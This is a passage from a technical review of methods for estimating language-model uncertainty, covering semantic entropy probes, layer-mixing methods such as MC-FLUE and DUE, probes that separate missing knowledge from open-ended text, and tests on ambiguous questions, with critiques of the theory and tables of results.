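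Semantic entropy probes distinguished high from low semantic entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95 in tests on models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, using questions from TriviaQA, SQuAD, BioASQ and Natural Questions. They did only slightly worse when applied to the prompt alone. Some of this success came from recognizing the type of question. BioASQ contains many yes-no questions, which allow few different answers, so a probe can predict low entropy by identifying them.

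Another experiment suggests that the probes also respond to whether the model has the information needed to answer. Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question. The model's accuracy rose from 26 to 78 percent, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predicted probability of high entropy fell too, although it had been trained only on prompts without passages. Irrelevant passages would have been a useful control, since a longer prompt might change the hidden states in other ways.

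### Detecting errors on familiar and unfamiliar datasets

Kossen and colleagues then used the predicted entropy to detect wrong answers and compared the results with those of probes trained to predict correctness. On familiar datasets, the two kinds of probe did about equally well. The average difference in AUROC ranged from 0.020 in favor of the correctness probe to 0.028 in favor of the semantic entropy probe, depending on the model and answer length.

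On unfamiliar datasets, the semantic entropy probe outscored the other probe by 0.022 to 0.105, with the largest gap on Mistral-7B. Sampling still detected errors better than either probe.

One explanation is that correctness depends on facts outside the model, while semantic entropy depends only on the model and the prompt. A correctness probe may learn which subjects in its training set the model does badly on, which helps little on other subjects. Kossen and colleagues support this explanation by showing that hidden states predict semantic entropy better than they predict correctness. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) also found that hidden-state probes transfer poorly, losing about 0.30 AUROC on unfamiliar datasets.

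How a probe is fitted also matters. Both probes in the 2024 comparison were logistic regressions. Braun and colleagues found that a mean-difference probe trained on correctness lost far less performance than a logistic regression when the benchmark changed. Fitting the correctness probe that way in the 2024 comparison might have narrowed the gap between the two.

Later results on familiar datasets are less favorable to semantic entropy probes. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives AUROC for detecting wrong answers, averaged over the models.

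| Score | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.826 | 0.760 | 0.702 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.745 | 0.723 | 0.610 |
| Correctness probe | 0.801 | 0.721 | 0.659 |

Semantic entropy computed from samples scored higher than the semantic entropy probe in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, although on Gemma 3 4B the difference was 0.004 on TriviaQA and 0.001 on BioASQ. The correctness probe scored higher than the semantic entropy probe in nine of the twelve. On MedicalQA with Ministral 8B, the semantic entropy probe scored 0.539, close to chance, while semantic entropy computed from samples scored 0.772.

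Phillips and colleagues trained each probe on about 700 questions, compared with 2,000 for short answers in the original study, and their probes used only hidden states from the prompt. Both choices may have widened the gap between the probes and sampling. The researchers also didn't test the probes on unfamiliar datasets, where semantic entropy probes had shown their main advantage.

*OpenHalDet* trains its "Semantic Entropy Probe" on labels that mark answers as correct or hallucinated, which makes it a correctness probe. Its scores therefore don't measure how well a probe trained on semantic entropy works.

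A probe can also predict the whole distribution of sampled answers instead of a single number. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) trains a small model to do this from the prompt, representing the distribution as a probability density over the answers' meanings. The model's estimates of spread were competitive with sampling, but it didn't beat specialized probes on any single task. Its advantage is that it can also score an individual answer by how probable that answer is under the predicted distribution.

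### What a successful probe measures

A perfect semantic entropy probe would exactly predict the semantic entropy computed from samples. It would therefore miss wrong answers that the model repeats in every sample, because their semantic entropy is zero and training labels them "low". Models make many such errors on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), semantic entropy from five samples had an AUROC of only 0.58 on TruthfulQA, while correctness probes reached 0.77 to 0.92.

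The probe also can't distinguish missing knowledge from an open question when semantic entropy doesn't. Semantic entropy is high when a model names several actors in answer to "Who played Spiderman?" and when it guesses at an obscure date, so both questions get the same training label. The experiment with added passages doesn't show which of the two the probe detects, because a passage that supplies the answer reduces both missing knowledge and the variety of answers.

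The probe and semantic entropy estimate the same quantity, so agreement between them is weak confirmation that an answer is unreliable. The probe could still help correct sampling noise, since ten samples give only a rough estimate of the entropy and the probe draws on patterns from thousands of other questions. That would improve the measurement of variation across responses but wouldn't add a different kind of evidence.

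### MC-FLUE: random mixtures of layers

In *FLUE*, Gao, Gong and colleagues (2025) tried to imitate sampling within a single response by adding randomness to its hidden states. They say their method, MC-FLUE, measures "knowledge uncertainty". It selects a run of layers whose hidden states point in similar directions, with a cosine of at least 0.75 between any two. For each token, it averages these layers' hidden states using random weights that add up to 1, with new weights for every coordinate. For example, if a coordinate is 2.0, 2.2 and 2.6 in three layers and the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is 2.18. Repeating this ten times gives ten versions of the model's output for one token. A small network then combines the token scores into a score for the whole response.

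The theoretical argument starts with a bound. Let $y$ be the next token, $h$ the hidden state at a layer near the end of the model, and $\theta$ the parameters. Proposition 1 states that, approximately,

$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\, H(y \mid \theta) \le \mathbb{E}_\theta\, H(h \mid \theta) + \delta$$

where $\delta$ is small. For discrete variables, an inequality of this form follows from the chain rule of entropy, $H(y) \le H(h) + H(y \mid h)$. The paper assumes that the last term is very small, because late hidden states are highly informative about the output.

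That assumption fails for uncertain tokens. Once the parameters and the preceding text are fixed, $h$ has only one possible value, so its entropy is zero, and $H(y \mid h)$ contains all the uncertainty about the token. If the model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, $\delta$ must be at least 0.693, which is the entire entropy the proposition was meant to bound. The random weights add variation to $h$, but the model doesn't use them when it generates the token.

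The bound also concerns the wrong quantity for measuring missing knowledge. Its left side is the expected conditional entropy, which is the aleatoric term in the entropy decomposition, so even a correct upper bound on it would give no information about the epistemic term.

MC-FLUE is related to Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network several times while switching off random units. Researchers often treat the resulting networks as approximate samples from a distribution over parameters. According to Proposition 2, the outputs of MC-FLUE and dropout become identical in distribution as the selected layers become perfectly similar and the setting $\alpha$ goes to infinity.

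A large $\alpha$ makes the random weights nearly equal. With five layers, each weight averages 0.2, and its standard deviation is 0.16 at $\alpha = 1$ but only 0.018 at $\alpha = 100$. In the limit, every draw gives the same mixture, so MC-FLUE stops varying, and dropout could match it only if it stopped varying too. The proposition therefore doesn't establish that the two methods agree when their outputs vary, and in the experiments the layers' cosines could be as low as 0.75.

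According to Proposition 3, MC-FLUE approximates averaging over parameter settings because its average output is close to dropout's. But epistemic uncertainty depends on how much the outputs differ between settings. As in the "kichwa" example, that can't be determined from their average.

MC-FLUE may still detect errors without this justification. Its average AUROC across eight models was higher than that of semantic entropy on TriviaQA (0.808 vs. 0.767), Natural Questions (0.775 vs. 0.751) and SQuAD (0.800 vs. 0.754), but lower on BioASQ (0.807 vs. 0.867) and a set of school arithmetic problems (0.770 vs. 0.869). On Llama-3.1-8B, MC-FLUE was worse on all five datasets, scoring 0.578 on BioASQ compared with 0.886 for semantic entropy. MC-FLUE's token scores also correlated strongly with a measure based on ordinary token entropy from a single model, as would be expected if the random mixtures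 mostly recover the uncertainty already visible in the token probabilities.

### Dual-Side Uncertainty Estimation and the epistemic label

*Dual-Side Uncertainty Estimation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a later method, DUE, which uses similar mixtures to produce a score for errors in a model's response, labeled epistemic. The model reads images and text to infer why someone published a social-media post or why a shopper might buy two products together. DUE also produces a score for whether the image and text belong together, labeled aleatoric.

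For the epistemic score, DUE forms ten weighted mixtures of the last five layers' hidden states for each token, using one weight per layer. It passes each mixture through the model's output layer, averages the ten resulting distributions into $\bar{p}_t$, and computes the entropy $H(\bar{p}_t)$. A recurrent network takes these entropies in order and produces a score for the response. Its training labels measure how far each training response differed from a reference answer.

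Three propositions accompany the method:

- **Information.** If the next token has very little entropy once the mixed hidden state is known, the mixture retains nearly all the information about that token. This repeats the doubtful assumption in *FLUE*.
- **Distance.** If the chosen layers have similar directions and lengths, every mixture stays close to them. If the output layer also responds smoothly to changes in its input, the output distributions stay close to one another.
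- **Convergence.** With more independent mixtures, the calculated entropy approaches the entropy of the average distribution over all possible mixtures.

The distance and convergence results are sound, but they concern the mixtures' behavior, not the model's knowledge. Gao, Hu and colleagues say they don't claim the mixtures are exact samples from a distribution over parameters. Liang and colleagues point out that the epistemic term in the entropy decomposition requires such a distribution. DUE keeps the parameters fixed, so under this definition its mixtures contain no epistemic uncertainty.

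One could treat each mixture as a stand-in for a different parameter setting. The label would still be wrong, because DUE uses the total entropy:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar{p}_t)}_{\text{DUE's token score}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} H\big(p_t^{(s)}\big)}_{\text{average entropy}} + \underbrace{H(\bar{p}_t) - \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} H\big(p_t^{(s)}\big)}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

Here $p_t^{(s)}$ is the distribution from mixture $s$, and $S$ is the number of mixtures. Only the disagreement corresponds to the epistemic term. If all ten mixtures give the same two tokens probabilities of 0.5 each, the disagreement is zero, but DUE's token score is 0.693.

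The recurrent network doesn't solve this problem, because its labels measure how wrong a response was but don't distinguish missing knowledge from a question with several good answers as the cause. DUE's score is therefore better described as a learned predictor of errors.

The probe had modest success at predicting wrong answers from Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. Its AUROC was 0.631 on social-media posts and 0.548 on shopping, compared with 0.578 and 0.514 for average token entropy and 0.496 and 0.525 for semantic entropy computed from samples. Semantic entropy probably did poorly because people can have many plausible reasons for posting a video or buying two products, so answers can vary without being wrong.

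### One pass or ten generations

Semantic entropy requires sampling about ten extra answers to every question. Grouping ten answers by meaning takes 18 entailment checks if they all agree and 90 if they all differ, since each comparison runs in both directions. A probe only multiplies a hidden state by its weights once, but it needs training beforehand.

| Method | For each new question | Before use |
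|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Ten sampled answers and grouping | Nothing |
| Semantic entropy probe | One linear calculation | Ten sampled answers and grouping for each training question |
| Correctness probe | One linear calculation | One graded answer for each training question |
| DUE's epistemic score | Ten mixtures per token and a small network | One graded answer for each training item |

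Training a semantic entropy probe on 2,000 questions requires 20,000 sampled answers, ten per question, which is as many as computing semantic entropy directly for 2,000 new questions. Once trained, the probe eliminates nearly all of the sampling, but it has to be retrained for each new model. Training a correctness probe requires generating far fewer answers, but it needs reference answers or a reliable judge.

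Measured times show similar savings for the mixing methods. On a sample of SQuAD questions with Llama-2-7B, MC-FLUE took 15 minutes and semantic entropy took 76. Gao, Hu and colleagues report that one response took 93 seconds on average with their hardware, and five more took 465. They therefore calculate that sampling takes six times as long as generating a single response. They list DUE as taking 1.0 times as long, although its ten mixtures require ten extra runs of the output layer for each token.

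Better estimators also reduce the number of samples needed. The Bayesian method in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* draws more samples for harder questions and needs an average of five or six instead of ten. A probe that uses only the prompt's hidden state needs none, so a system can decline to answer before the model generates any text.

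## Probes that tell missing knowledge from open-ended text

The labels used to train semantic entropy probes don't distinguish missing knowledge from open questions. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) trained probes on labels that at least roughly separate the two. They used ordinary text instead of questions and classified a model's uncertainty about each next token.

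One of their examples is Vänern, a lake in Sweden. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one right continuation, so a model that spreads its probability over several continuations there lacks knowledge. "Vänern is" can continue in many ways, and even a model with complete knowledge of the lake couldn't reliably predict the next word. A small model may spread its probability equally widely in both places, so the probe has to find some other difference between the hidden states.

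### Labels from a larger model

Nobody knows the true probabilities of the next word in free text, so Ahdritz and colleagues used a much larger model's predictions as a stand-in for them. They ran a small and a large model over the same text and looked at tokens where the small one was unsure. If the large model was nearly certain, they labeled the small model's uncertainty epistemic, because a better model did not share it. If the large model was just as unsure, they called the uncertainty "aleatoric-like".

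In the main experiments, the small model was LLaMA 7B and the large one was LLaMA 30B or 65B. The text came from Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ended, because a large model that had memorized a passage would assign high probability to every word in it, including words that nobody could have predicted otherwise.

The two models' entropies are strongly correlated, so a probe could score well by estimating only the small model's entropy. To prevent this, the researchers kept only tokens where the small model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits, the entropy of an even choice among four to eight tokens. Within this band the correlation is negligible. They labeled a token epistemic if the large model's entropy was below 0.2 bits and aleatoric-like if it was within 0.1 bits of the small model's, and dropped the rest. For example, if the small model's entropy is 2.5 bits,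 a large-model entropy of 0.1 makes the token epistemic, 2.45 makes it aleatoric-like, and 1.2 removes it from the test.

A probe could also rely on the preceding token, since almost any model is unsure what follows a period. Ahdritz and colleagues therefore balanced the two classes separately for each preceding token. If "the" came before 300 epistemic tokens and 900 aleatoric-like ones, they would randomly discard about 600 of the aleatoric-like tokens.

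### Results on LLaMA and Pythia

The table shows results for linear probes that read a middle layer of the small model. AUROC here is the chance that a random epistemic token scores higher than a random aleatoric-like one. All probes were trained on Wikipedia text, and the last three columns show how well they transferred to other kinds of text.

| Small and large model | Probe | Entropy threshold | Threshold after fine-tuning | Probe on code | Probe on European Parliament | Probe on Stack Exchange |
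|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B and 65B | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA 7B and 30B | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Pythia 1.4B and 12B | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

The entropy threshold uses only the small model's entropy. Ahdritz and colleagues also tested a fine-tuned version, for which they first trained the small model's output layer to imitate the large model's predictions. This checks whether the probe does better only because of its extra training on this kind of text. Such training explains some of the gap between the probe and the threshold on Pythia, but little of it on LLaMA.

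Entropy scores low partly because of the design, since the band removes most of the variation that a threshold could use. The score of 0.93 for hidden states, against 0.54 for entropy, shows that hidden states contain information about the kind of uncertainty that can't be recovered from the amount of uncertainty. It doesn't show that they are that much better than entropy on ordinary text.

Some of that information may come from simple cues in the prompt's words, since probes on Pythia 1.4B could already separate the classes from the first layer's hidden states. Ahdritz and colleagues treat the first-layer result as a loose upper bound on what a probe can achieve from such cues. However, the LLaMA probes still reached about 0.8 on computer code, where a probe that had learned only patterns in Wikipedia articles should have failed. Pythia's 0.67 on code depends partly on the layer, since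 a probe on the last layer reached 0.75.

### From balanced tests to ordinary text

A working system can't discard the tokens that are hard to label. When Ahdritz and colleagues removed the gap between the classes and split them at a large-model entropy of 1 bit, the linear probe's accuracy with LLaMA 65B fell from 85 to 75 percent, and its AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.83. As expected, accuracy was only about 50 percent for tokens close to the boundary, because a token at 0.95 bits hardly differs from one at 1.05. Moving the boundary to 0.5 or 0.2 bits made little difference.

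The balanced classes are a bigger obstacle because, in ordinary text, the large model is rarely certain where the small one is this unsure. Suppose that 100 of 2,000 such tokens are epistemic and a probe classifies 85 percent of each class correctly. It flags 85 epistemic tokens and 285 others, so only 23 percent of the tokens it flags are epistemic.

Ahdritz and colleagues also trained probes to predict the large model's entropy on unbalanced text, then flagged tokens with a predicted entropy below 1 bit. With a small neural network as the probe, 70 percent of the flags were correct, but the probe found only 14 percent of the tokens it should have flagged. A linear probe found 2 percent, and its mean squared error of 0.37 was hardly better than the 0.39 from guessing that the large model's entropy equals the small model's. Training the network on more of the rare cases and penalizing predictions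 that were too low raised the share it found to 27 percent but cut the share of correct flags to 49 percent.

### Does the model copy a hint?

Ahdritz and colleagues also devised the In-Context Learning Test, which needs no larger model and no training. It takes the small model's most probable next tokens and tries each one as a hint. Each new prompt contains the original text followed by the candidate token, then a marker that begins a new document, then the original text again. If the model lacks a fact, it should repeat the hint. If the text is open-ended, seeing one continuation should do little to make the model repeat it. The score is the lowest next-token entropy across these prompts, and a low value suggests missing knowledge.

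Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, prove that a version of this idea works under certain conditions. They train a model on pairs of independent answers to the same question and let it see the first answer while it predicts the second. Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability the model gives to answer $y$ at first, and $p(y \mid y, x)$ the probability after it has seen someone else answer $y$. The measure of missing knowledge is

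$$V(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)\,\big[p(y \mid y, x) - p(y \mid x)\big]$$

If the model's predictions of pairs are calibrated, $V$ is the variance of the true probability of $y$ across the questions the model can't tell apart. For a fair coin, seeing one flip land heads leaves the probability of heads on the next flip at 0.5, so $V$ is 0. For someone who doesn't know whether "kichwa" means head or tail, one expert's answer moves the probability from 0.5 to 1, so $V$ is 0.25. Both values match the epistemic terms in the variance decomposition.

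Ordinary language models don't train on such pairs, so the proof doesn't cover them. Ahdritz and colleagues first checked whether a transformer can learn to copy selectively. They trained a model with about 100 million parameters on artificial questions with one-bit answers. The answer to an "epistemic" question was drawn at random once and then fixed, while the answer to an "aleatoric" question was redrawn every time. In the examples they show, the model initially gave the two possible answers roughly even odds on both kinds of question. After a hint, it favored the suggested answer to the epistemic question, whether or not the hint was correct, but didn't change its prediction for the aleatoric one. Unlike real text, however, every question began with a bit that marked its type.

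On Wikipedia text, the test worked moderately well for LLaMA.

| Small and large model | Small model's entropy | Hint test | Entropy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B and 30B | 2 to 3 bits | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| LLaMA 7B and 30B | 3 to 4 bits | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| LLaMA 7B and 65B | 2 to 3 bits | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| LLaMA 7B and 65B | 3 to 4 bits | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| LLaMA 30B and 65B | 2 to 3 bits | 0.61 | 0.55 |

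These AUROCs are far below those of the trained probes, and they depend on details of the prompt. In a separate comparison, removing the marker between the two copies of the text lowered AUROC from 0.68 to 0.56. Using random tokens as hints, instead of the model's own candidates, still gave 0.61. So part of the signal comes from a general tendency to copy hints, even ones that make no sense.

The test failed on three Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters, where its AUROC was 0.53 to 0.54, no better than entropy alone. Pythia tends to repeat whatever is in its prompt, so its copying doesn't indicate whether it knows the answer. Ahdritz and colleagues suspect this is due to how the training data marked boundaries between documents, but they didn't confirm it. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) describes a similar problem more generally, in which a model may repeat text because it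 lacks knowledge or because it has become overconfident in a repeating pattern. The tendency to repeat is also a problem for iterative prompting, which feeds answers back to the model.

### How good a stand-in is the larger model?

The aleatoric-like class contains every token on which the large model is unsure, including those where it also lacks knowledge. One text in the test gives Anastas Ngjela's birth date and breaks off at what seems to be the start of his date of death. That date is a fact, but LLaMA 30B was unsure of it, so the label was aleatoric-like. The hint test classified the token as epistemic, which was arguably right but counted as an error.

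Mistakes like this can distort the AUROC in either direction. Suppose a probe detected missing knowledge perfectly, but 14 percent of the aleatoric-like tokens were really epistemic. The probe would score those as high as the correctly labeled epistemic tokens, and its AUROC would be 0.93 instead of 1. But a probe trained on these labels can also learn their mistakes. If the large model lacks the death dates of most obscure people, the probe can learn to classify those dates as aleatoric-like, and its AUROC will be too high.

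The label "epistemic" also covers more than missing facts. In one example, an article about a football competition in Northern Ireland broke off after the word "The", and LLaMA 30B was certain of the next token. That token seems to depend more on how such articles usually continue than on facts about football. The label is defensible because the small model is missing something it could learn, but a warning at that word wouldn't help a reader worried about false statements.

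With a larger model, fewer of these labels should be wrong. Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues (2025), in *When an LLM is apprehensive about its answers*, compared Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that entropy separated right from wrong answers more clearly in the larger ones. The largest model's correct answers clustered near zero entropy. But the choice between LLaMA 30B and 65B made little difference. A linear probe on the last layer, trained with labels from the 30B model, had an AUROC of 0.90 on test labels from the 30B model and 0.87 on those from the 65B model. The two models share much of their training data, so they probably share many gaps in knowledge.

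*Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* uses another stand-in, the same model with an ideal prompt that brings its predictions as close as possible to the truth. Ahdritz and colleagues tried to avoid stand-ins by writing prompts from Wikidata, a database of facts. "Stockholm is located in" has one right answer, while "Sweden is home to" has many, so the prompt's direction would determine its label. They couldn't make the prompts varied enough or get the models to respond to them as intended.

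Their test also excludes tokens on which the small model is confident, so it can't detect confident errors. Such errors may be common in very small models. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) reports that average token entropy was below 0.01 bits in 32 of 35 combinations of model and dataset, whether the answers were right or wrong. Few of those tokens would fall in a band that starts at 2 bits.

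### Tokens, answers and samples

Whether uncertainty is reducible depends on what counts as the output, as Liang and colleagues point out. A model that knows the capital of France may still be unsure whether to begin with "Paris" or "It's". This uncertainty about the first token doesn't come from missing knowledge, and a larger model would share it, even though both answers mean the same thing. Much of the aleatoric-like uncertainty in free text probably comes from choosing words or what to mention next. A probe that recognizes this kind of uncertainty may not recognize a question with several right answers, and Ahdritz and colleagues didn't test such questions.

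They also did not compare their probes with methods that sample responses. A method that sampled many next tokens from the small model and used only their entropy would do no better than the entropy threshold, because the band keeps that entropy nearly constant. But samples also show which tokens are competing. "Sweden", "Finland" and "Norway" look like guesses at a fact, while "a", "the" and "located" look like different ways to begin a sentence. A method that used the content of the samples, or let each one run to the end of the sentence, might separate the two cases without reading any hidden states.

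### Evidence from newer models

The closest thing to a replication on newer models gave much worse results. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, also used a larger model as a reference but measured its distance from the small model instead of its entropy. If $r$ is the larger model's distribution over next tokens and $q$ the small model's, the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

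$$\mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, q) = \sum_y r(y) \ln \frac{r(y)}{q(y)}$$

Using the divergence avoids a weakness of the entropy labels. Suppose the small model divides its probability evenly among four surnames and the large model does the same with four mostly different ones. Both have an entropy of 2 bits, so the entropy labels would mark the uncertainty as aleatoric-like, but the divergence is large. The divergence also covers confident errors. If the large model is certain of a token to which the small model gives a probability of 0.1, the divergence is $\ln 10$, or about 2.30 nats, even if the small model puts the remaining 0.9 on a single other token.

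Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict this divergence from one hidden state, using a procedure adapted from Ahdritz and colleagues. They compared the probe with the model's entropy and with the disagreement among two or three separately trained models of similar size. The table shows $R^2$ for the largest models in each family, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always predicting the average.

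| Small model | Larger reference | Disagreement | Entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 410M | MPT-30B | 0.351 | 0.265 | 0.100 |
| DataDecide, 598M | OLMo-7B | 0.273 | 0.127 | −0.083 |
| Qwen, 14B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.536 | 0.096 | −1.349 |
| Delphi, 9.7B | Delphi 25B | 0.347 | 0.116 | −1.591 |

The probe was the worst predictor in every family, and in three of them it was worse than a constant guess. This doesn't refute the earlier result, because the two experiments used different amounts of data and different tasks. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted each probe on only 1,152 text positions, while Ahdritz and colleagues had a Wikipedia collection of about 18.5 million tokens before filtering, so the newer probes were more likely to fit noise. The task was also harder, since the probe had to predict an amount on unbalanced text, and the earlier linear probes had barely beaten a simple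 guess at a similar task.

The success of disagreement is consistent with *Predicting on the Edge* (2022), which reports that a small model's uncertainty helps identify the examples on which a larger model will do better, and that disagreement between models can identify them even better.

Most probe experiments on newer models don't test whether a probe can tell missing knowledge from open-ended text. In *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025) tried to measure "factual uncertainty", which they regard as close to epistemic uncertainty. On TriviaQA, their probes had AUROCs of 0.871 to 0.896 on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.791 to 0.835 for semantic entropy. But the probes predict whether an answer is correct, and nearly every trivia question has one right answer. Because the data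 contain so little aleatoric uncertainty, a high score can't show that a probe would distinguish it from epistemic uncertainty.

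## Ambiguous questions: when sampled answers differ for good reason

Suppose a model answers a question with A half the time and B the other half. If A and B are equally good answers, this distribution is exactly right, but if only A is true, the model is missing a fact. The samples look the same in both cases, with a semantic entropy of about 0.69.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used to compare a small model with a larger one, distinguishes the two cases. Here it is the average of $\ln(p^*/p)$ over the true distribution $p^*$, where $p$ is the model's distribution, which gives each answer probability 0.5. If both answers are equally true, each contributes $0.5\ln(0.5/0.5)$, so the divergence is 0. If only A is true, the divergence is $1 \cdot \ln(1/0.5) = \ln 2$, or about 0.693.

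Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, define epistemic uncertainty as this divergence. Aleatoric uncertainty is then the entropy of the true distribution, and the two add up to the cross-entropy:

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{CE}(p^*, p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{H(p^*)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

In the example, the total is 0.693 in both cases. It is all aleatoric when both answers are true and all epistemic when only one is. This definition compares one model with the truth, whereas mutual information compares plausible parameter settings with one another. The definition therefore counts confident errors, but computing it requires knowing the true distribution.

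Tomov and colleagues prove that this problem arises for any distribution $p$ over $K$ answers. The epistemic uncertainty is 0 if the true distribution equals $p$, and at least $\ln K$ if the only correct answer is the one with the lowest probability under $p$. If a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, its epistemic uncertainty could be anywhere from 0 to 2.30. Drawing more samples doesn't narrow this range, because even a perfect estimate of $p$ leaves both extremes possible.

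The proof covers only scores computed from the probabilities of the answers. A hidden state contains more information than the distribution it produces, so a probe might still tell the cases apart. A reader who knows something about the subject might also be able to do so by reading the answers.

### Why the scores work when only one answer is right

Entropy is much more informative if every question has exactly one right answer. The aleatoric term is then zero, and the epistemic uncertainty is $-\ln p(y^*)$, where $y^*$ is the right answer. Two theorems in *The Illusion of Certainty* connect this epistemic uncertainty to entropy.

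A model with high entropy spreads its probability widely, so it can't give much to any one answer, including the right one. With two possible answers, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 give an entropy of 0.50. At that entropy or higher, the right answer has a probability of at most 0.8, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least $-\ln 0.8$, or 0.22.

Low entropy can't give the same certainty, because the model may have settled on the wrong answer. The second theorem limits how often this happens:

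$$\Pr\big(\mathrm{EU} \le -\ln\gamma \,\big|\, H(p) \le \delta\big) \ge 1 - \frac{\bar{L}}{-\ln(1-\gamma)\,\Pr(H(p) \le \delta)}$$

EU is the epistemic uncertainty, $\bar{L}$ is the model's average loss, and $\gamma$ is the lowest probability the top answer can have when the entropy is at most $\delta$. For $\delta = 0.50$, $\gamma$ is again 0.8. If the average loss is 0.3 and 80 percent of predictions have an entropy of at most 0.50, then at least 77 percent of those predictions have an epistemic uncertainty of at most 0.22. With an average loss of 1.3, the lower bound on that percentage falls below zero, so it guarantees nothing. The theorem therefore supports trusting low entropy only when the model is usually right on that kind of question.

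Neither guarantee holds once questions may have several answers, because users rarely know how ambiguous a question is. If a user knew that a question had two equally good answers, they could calculate the epistemic uncertainty directly from the model's probabilities. It would be 0 for a 50/50 split and 0.51 for a 90/10 split, so low entropy would be the warning sign, rather than high entropy as it is for a question with only one correct answer.

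Ensembles have the same problem. Suppose two models are each certain of a different answer, and each answer is true half the time. Mutual information is at its maximum, but the average of the two predictions matches the truth exactly. This counterexample depends on judging the average, because each model on its own is badly wrong to give the other answer no probability.

### True distributions from Wikipedia

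To test uncertainty scores on ambiguous questions, Tomov and colleagues needed the true distribution of answers to each question. They took questions from AmbigQA and from a collection that Yang, Yoo and Lee (2025) introduced in *MAQA*, and rewrote them to ask for a single answer, as in "What is the name of one princess in *Frozen*?" They then searched English Wikipedia for passages containing a keyword from the question and a candidate answer, and had a language model check whether each passage stated the fact. For this question, 188 passages supported Elsa and 91 supported Anna, so the true probabilities are 0.67 and 0.33. The procedure produced 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA. Counts from two other large text collections gave similar distributions.

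The experiments used base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 14B, with 30 samples per question for semantic entropy and SAR. The table shows the chance, averaged over the six models, that the question with the higher epistemic uncertainty in a pair also gets the higher score. Random guessing would give 0.5.

| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA questions | AmbigQA questions |
|---|---|---|---|
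| Semantic entropy | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| SAR | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mutual information among three models | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Linear probe | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Small neural network as probe | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

On MAQA, the sampling scores were barely better than chance. They did somewhat better on AmbigQA, where many questions have one dominant answer. Performance fell steadily as the true entropy rose, and on the most ambiguous questions many scores ranked the model's errors in the wrong order.

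The gap between the two datasets widened with model size. From the 1-billion to the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, semantic entropy's score rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA. Small models often give varied answers because they don't know any right ones, so variation still indicates missing knowledge. A larger model is more likely to know several right answers, so its answers may vary for that reason instead.

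This experiment's definition of truth is open to a serious objection. A model that always answers "Elsa" is never wrong, but because it never answers "Anna", its epistemic uncertainty is about 0.9, which is higher than the 0.69 for a model that splits its answers evenly between a true one and a false one. (The calculation gives unsampled answers a probability of 0.01 to avoid dividing by zero.) The test therefore measures how well a score predicts departures from Wikipedia's frequencies, which may not matter to a user who wants one correct answer.

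This matters most for chat models, which for most questions, even ambiguous ones, gave the same answer in nearly every sample. Tomov and colleagues rightly treat this as a failure to represent the distribution, but it doesn't necessarily produce false answers.

### The hidden-state test

The probes in this comparison read the hidden state of the prompt's last token, before the model begins its answer. One was a linear regression and the other a network with two hidden layers, and both learned to predict epistemic uncertainty directly. The theorems don't cover hidden states, so these results are the only evidence against probing them.

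Tomov and colleagues conclude that hidden states, too, fail to capture anything beyond the answer distribution, though their results are less clear. The linear probe trailed semantic entropy for five of the six models on TriviaQA but beat it for all six on MAQA, by 0.04 to 0.07. The probe's average score fell by 0.08 from TriviaQA to MAQA, compared with 0.27 for semantic entropy.

In a second test, the probes only classified whether the epistemic uncertainty exceeded $\ln 2$. For the base version of Gemma 3 12B, the linear probe had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy on MAQA (0.69 versus 0.56) but a lower one on AmbigQA (0.64 versus 0.75).

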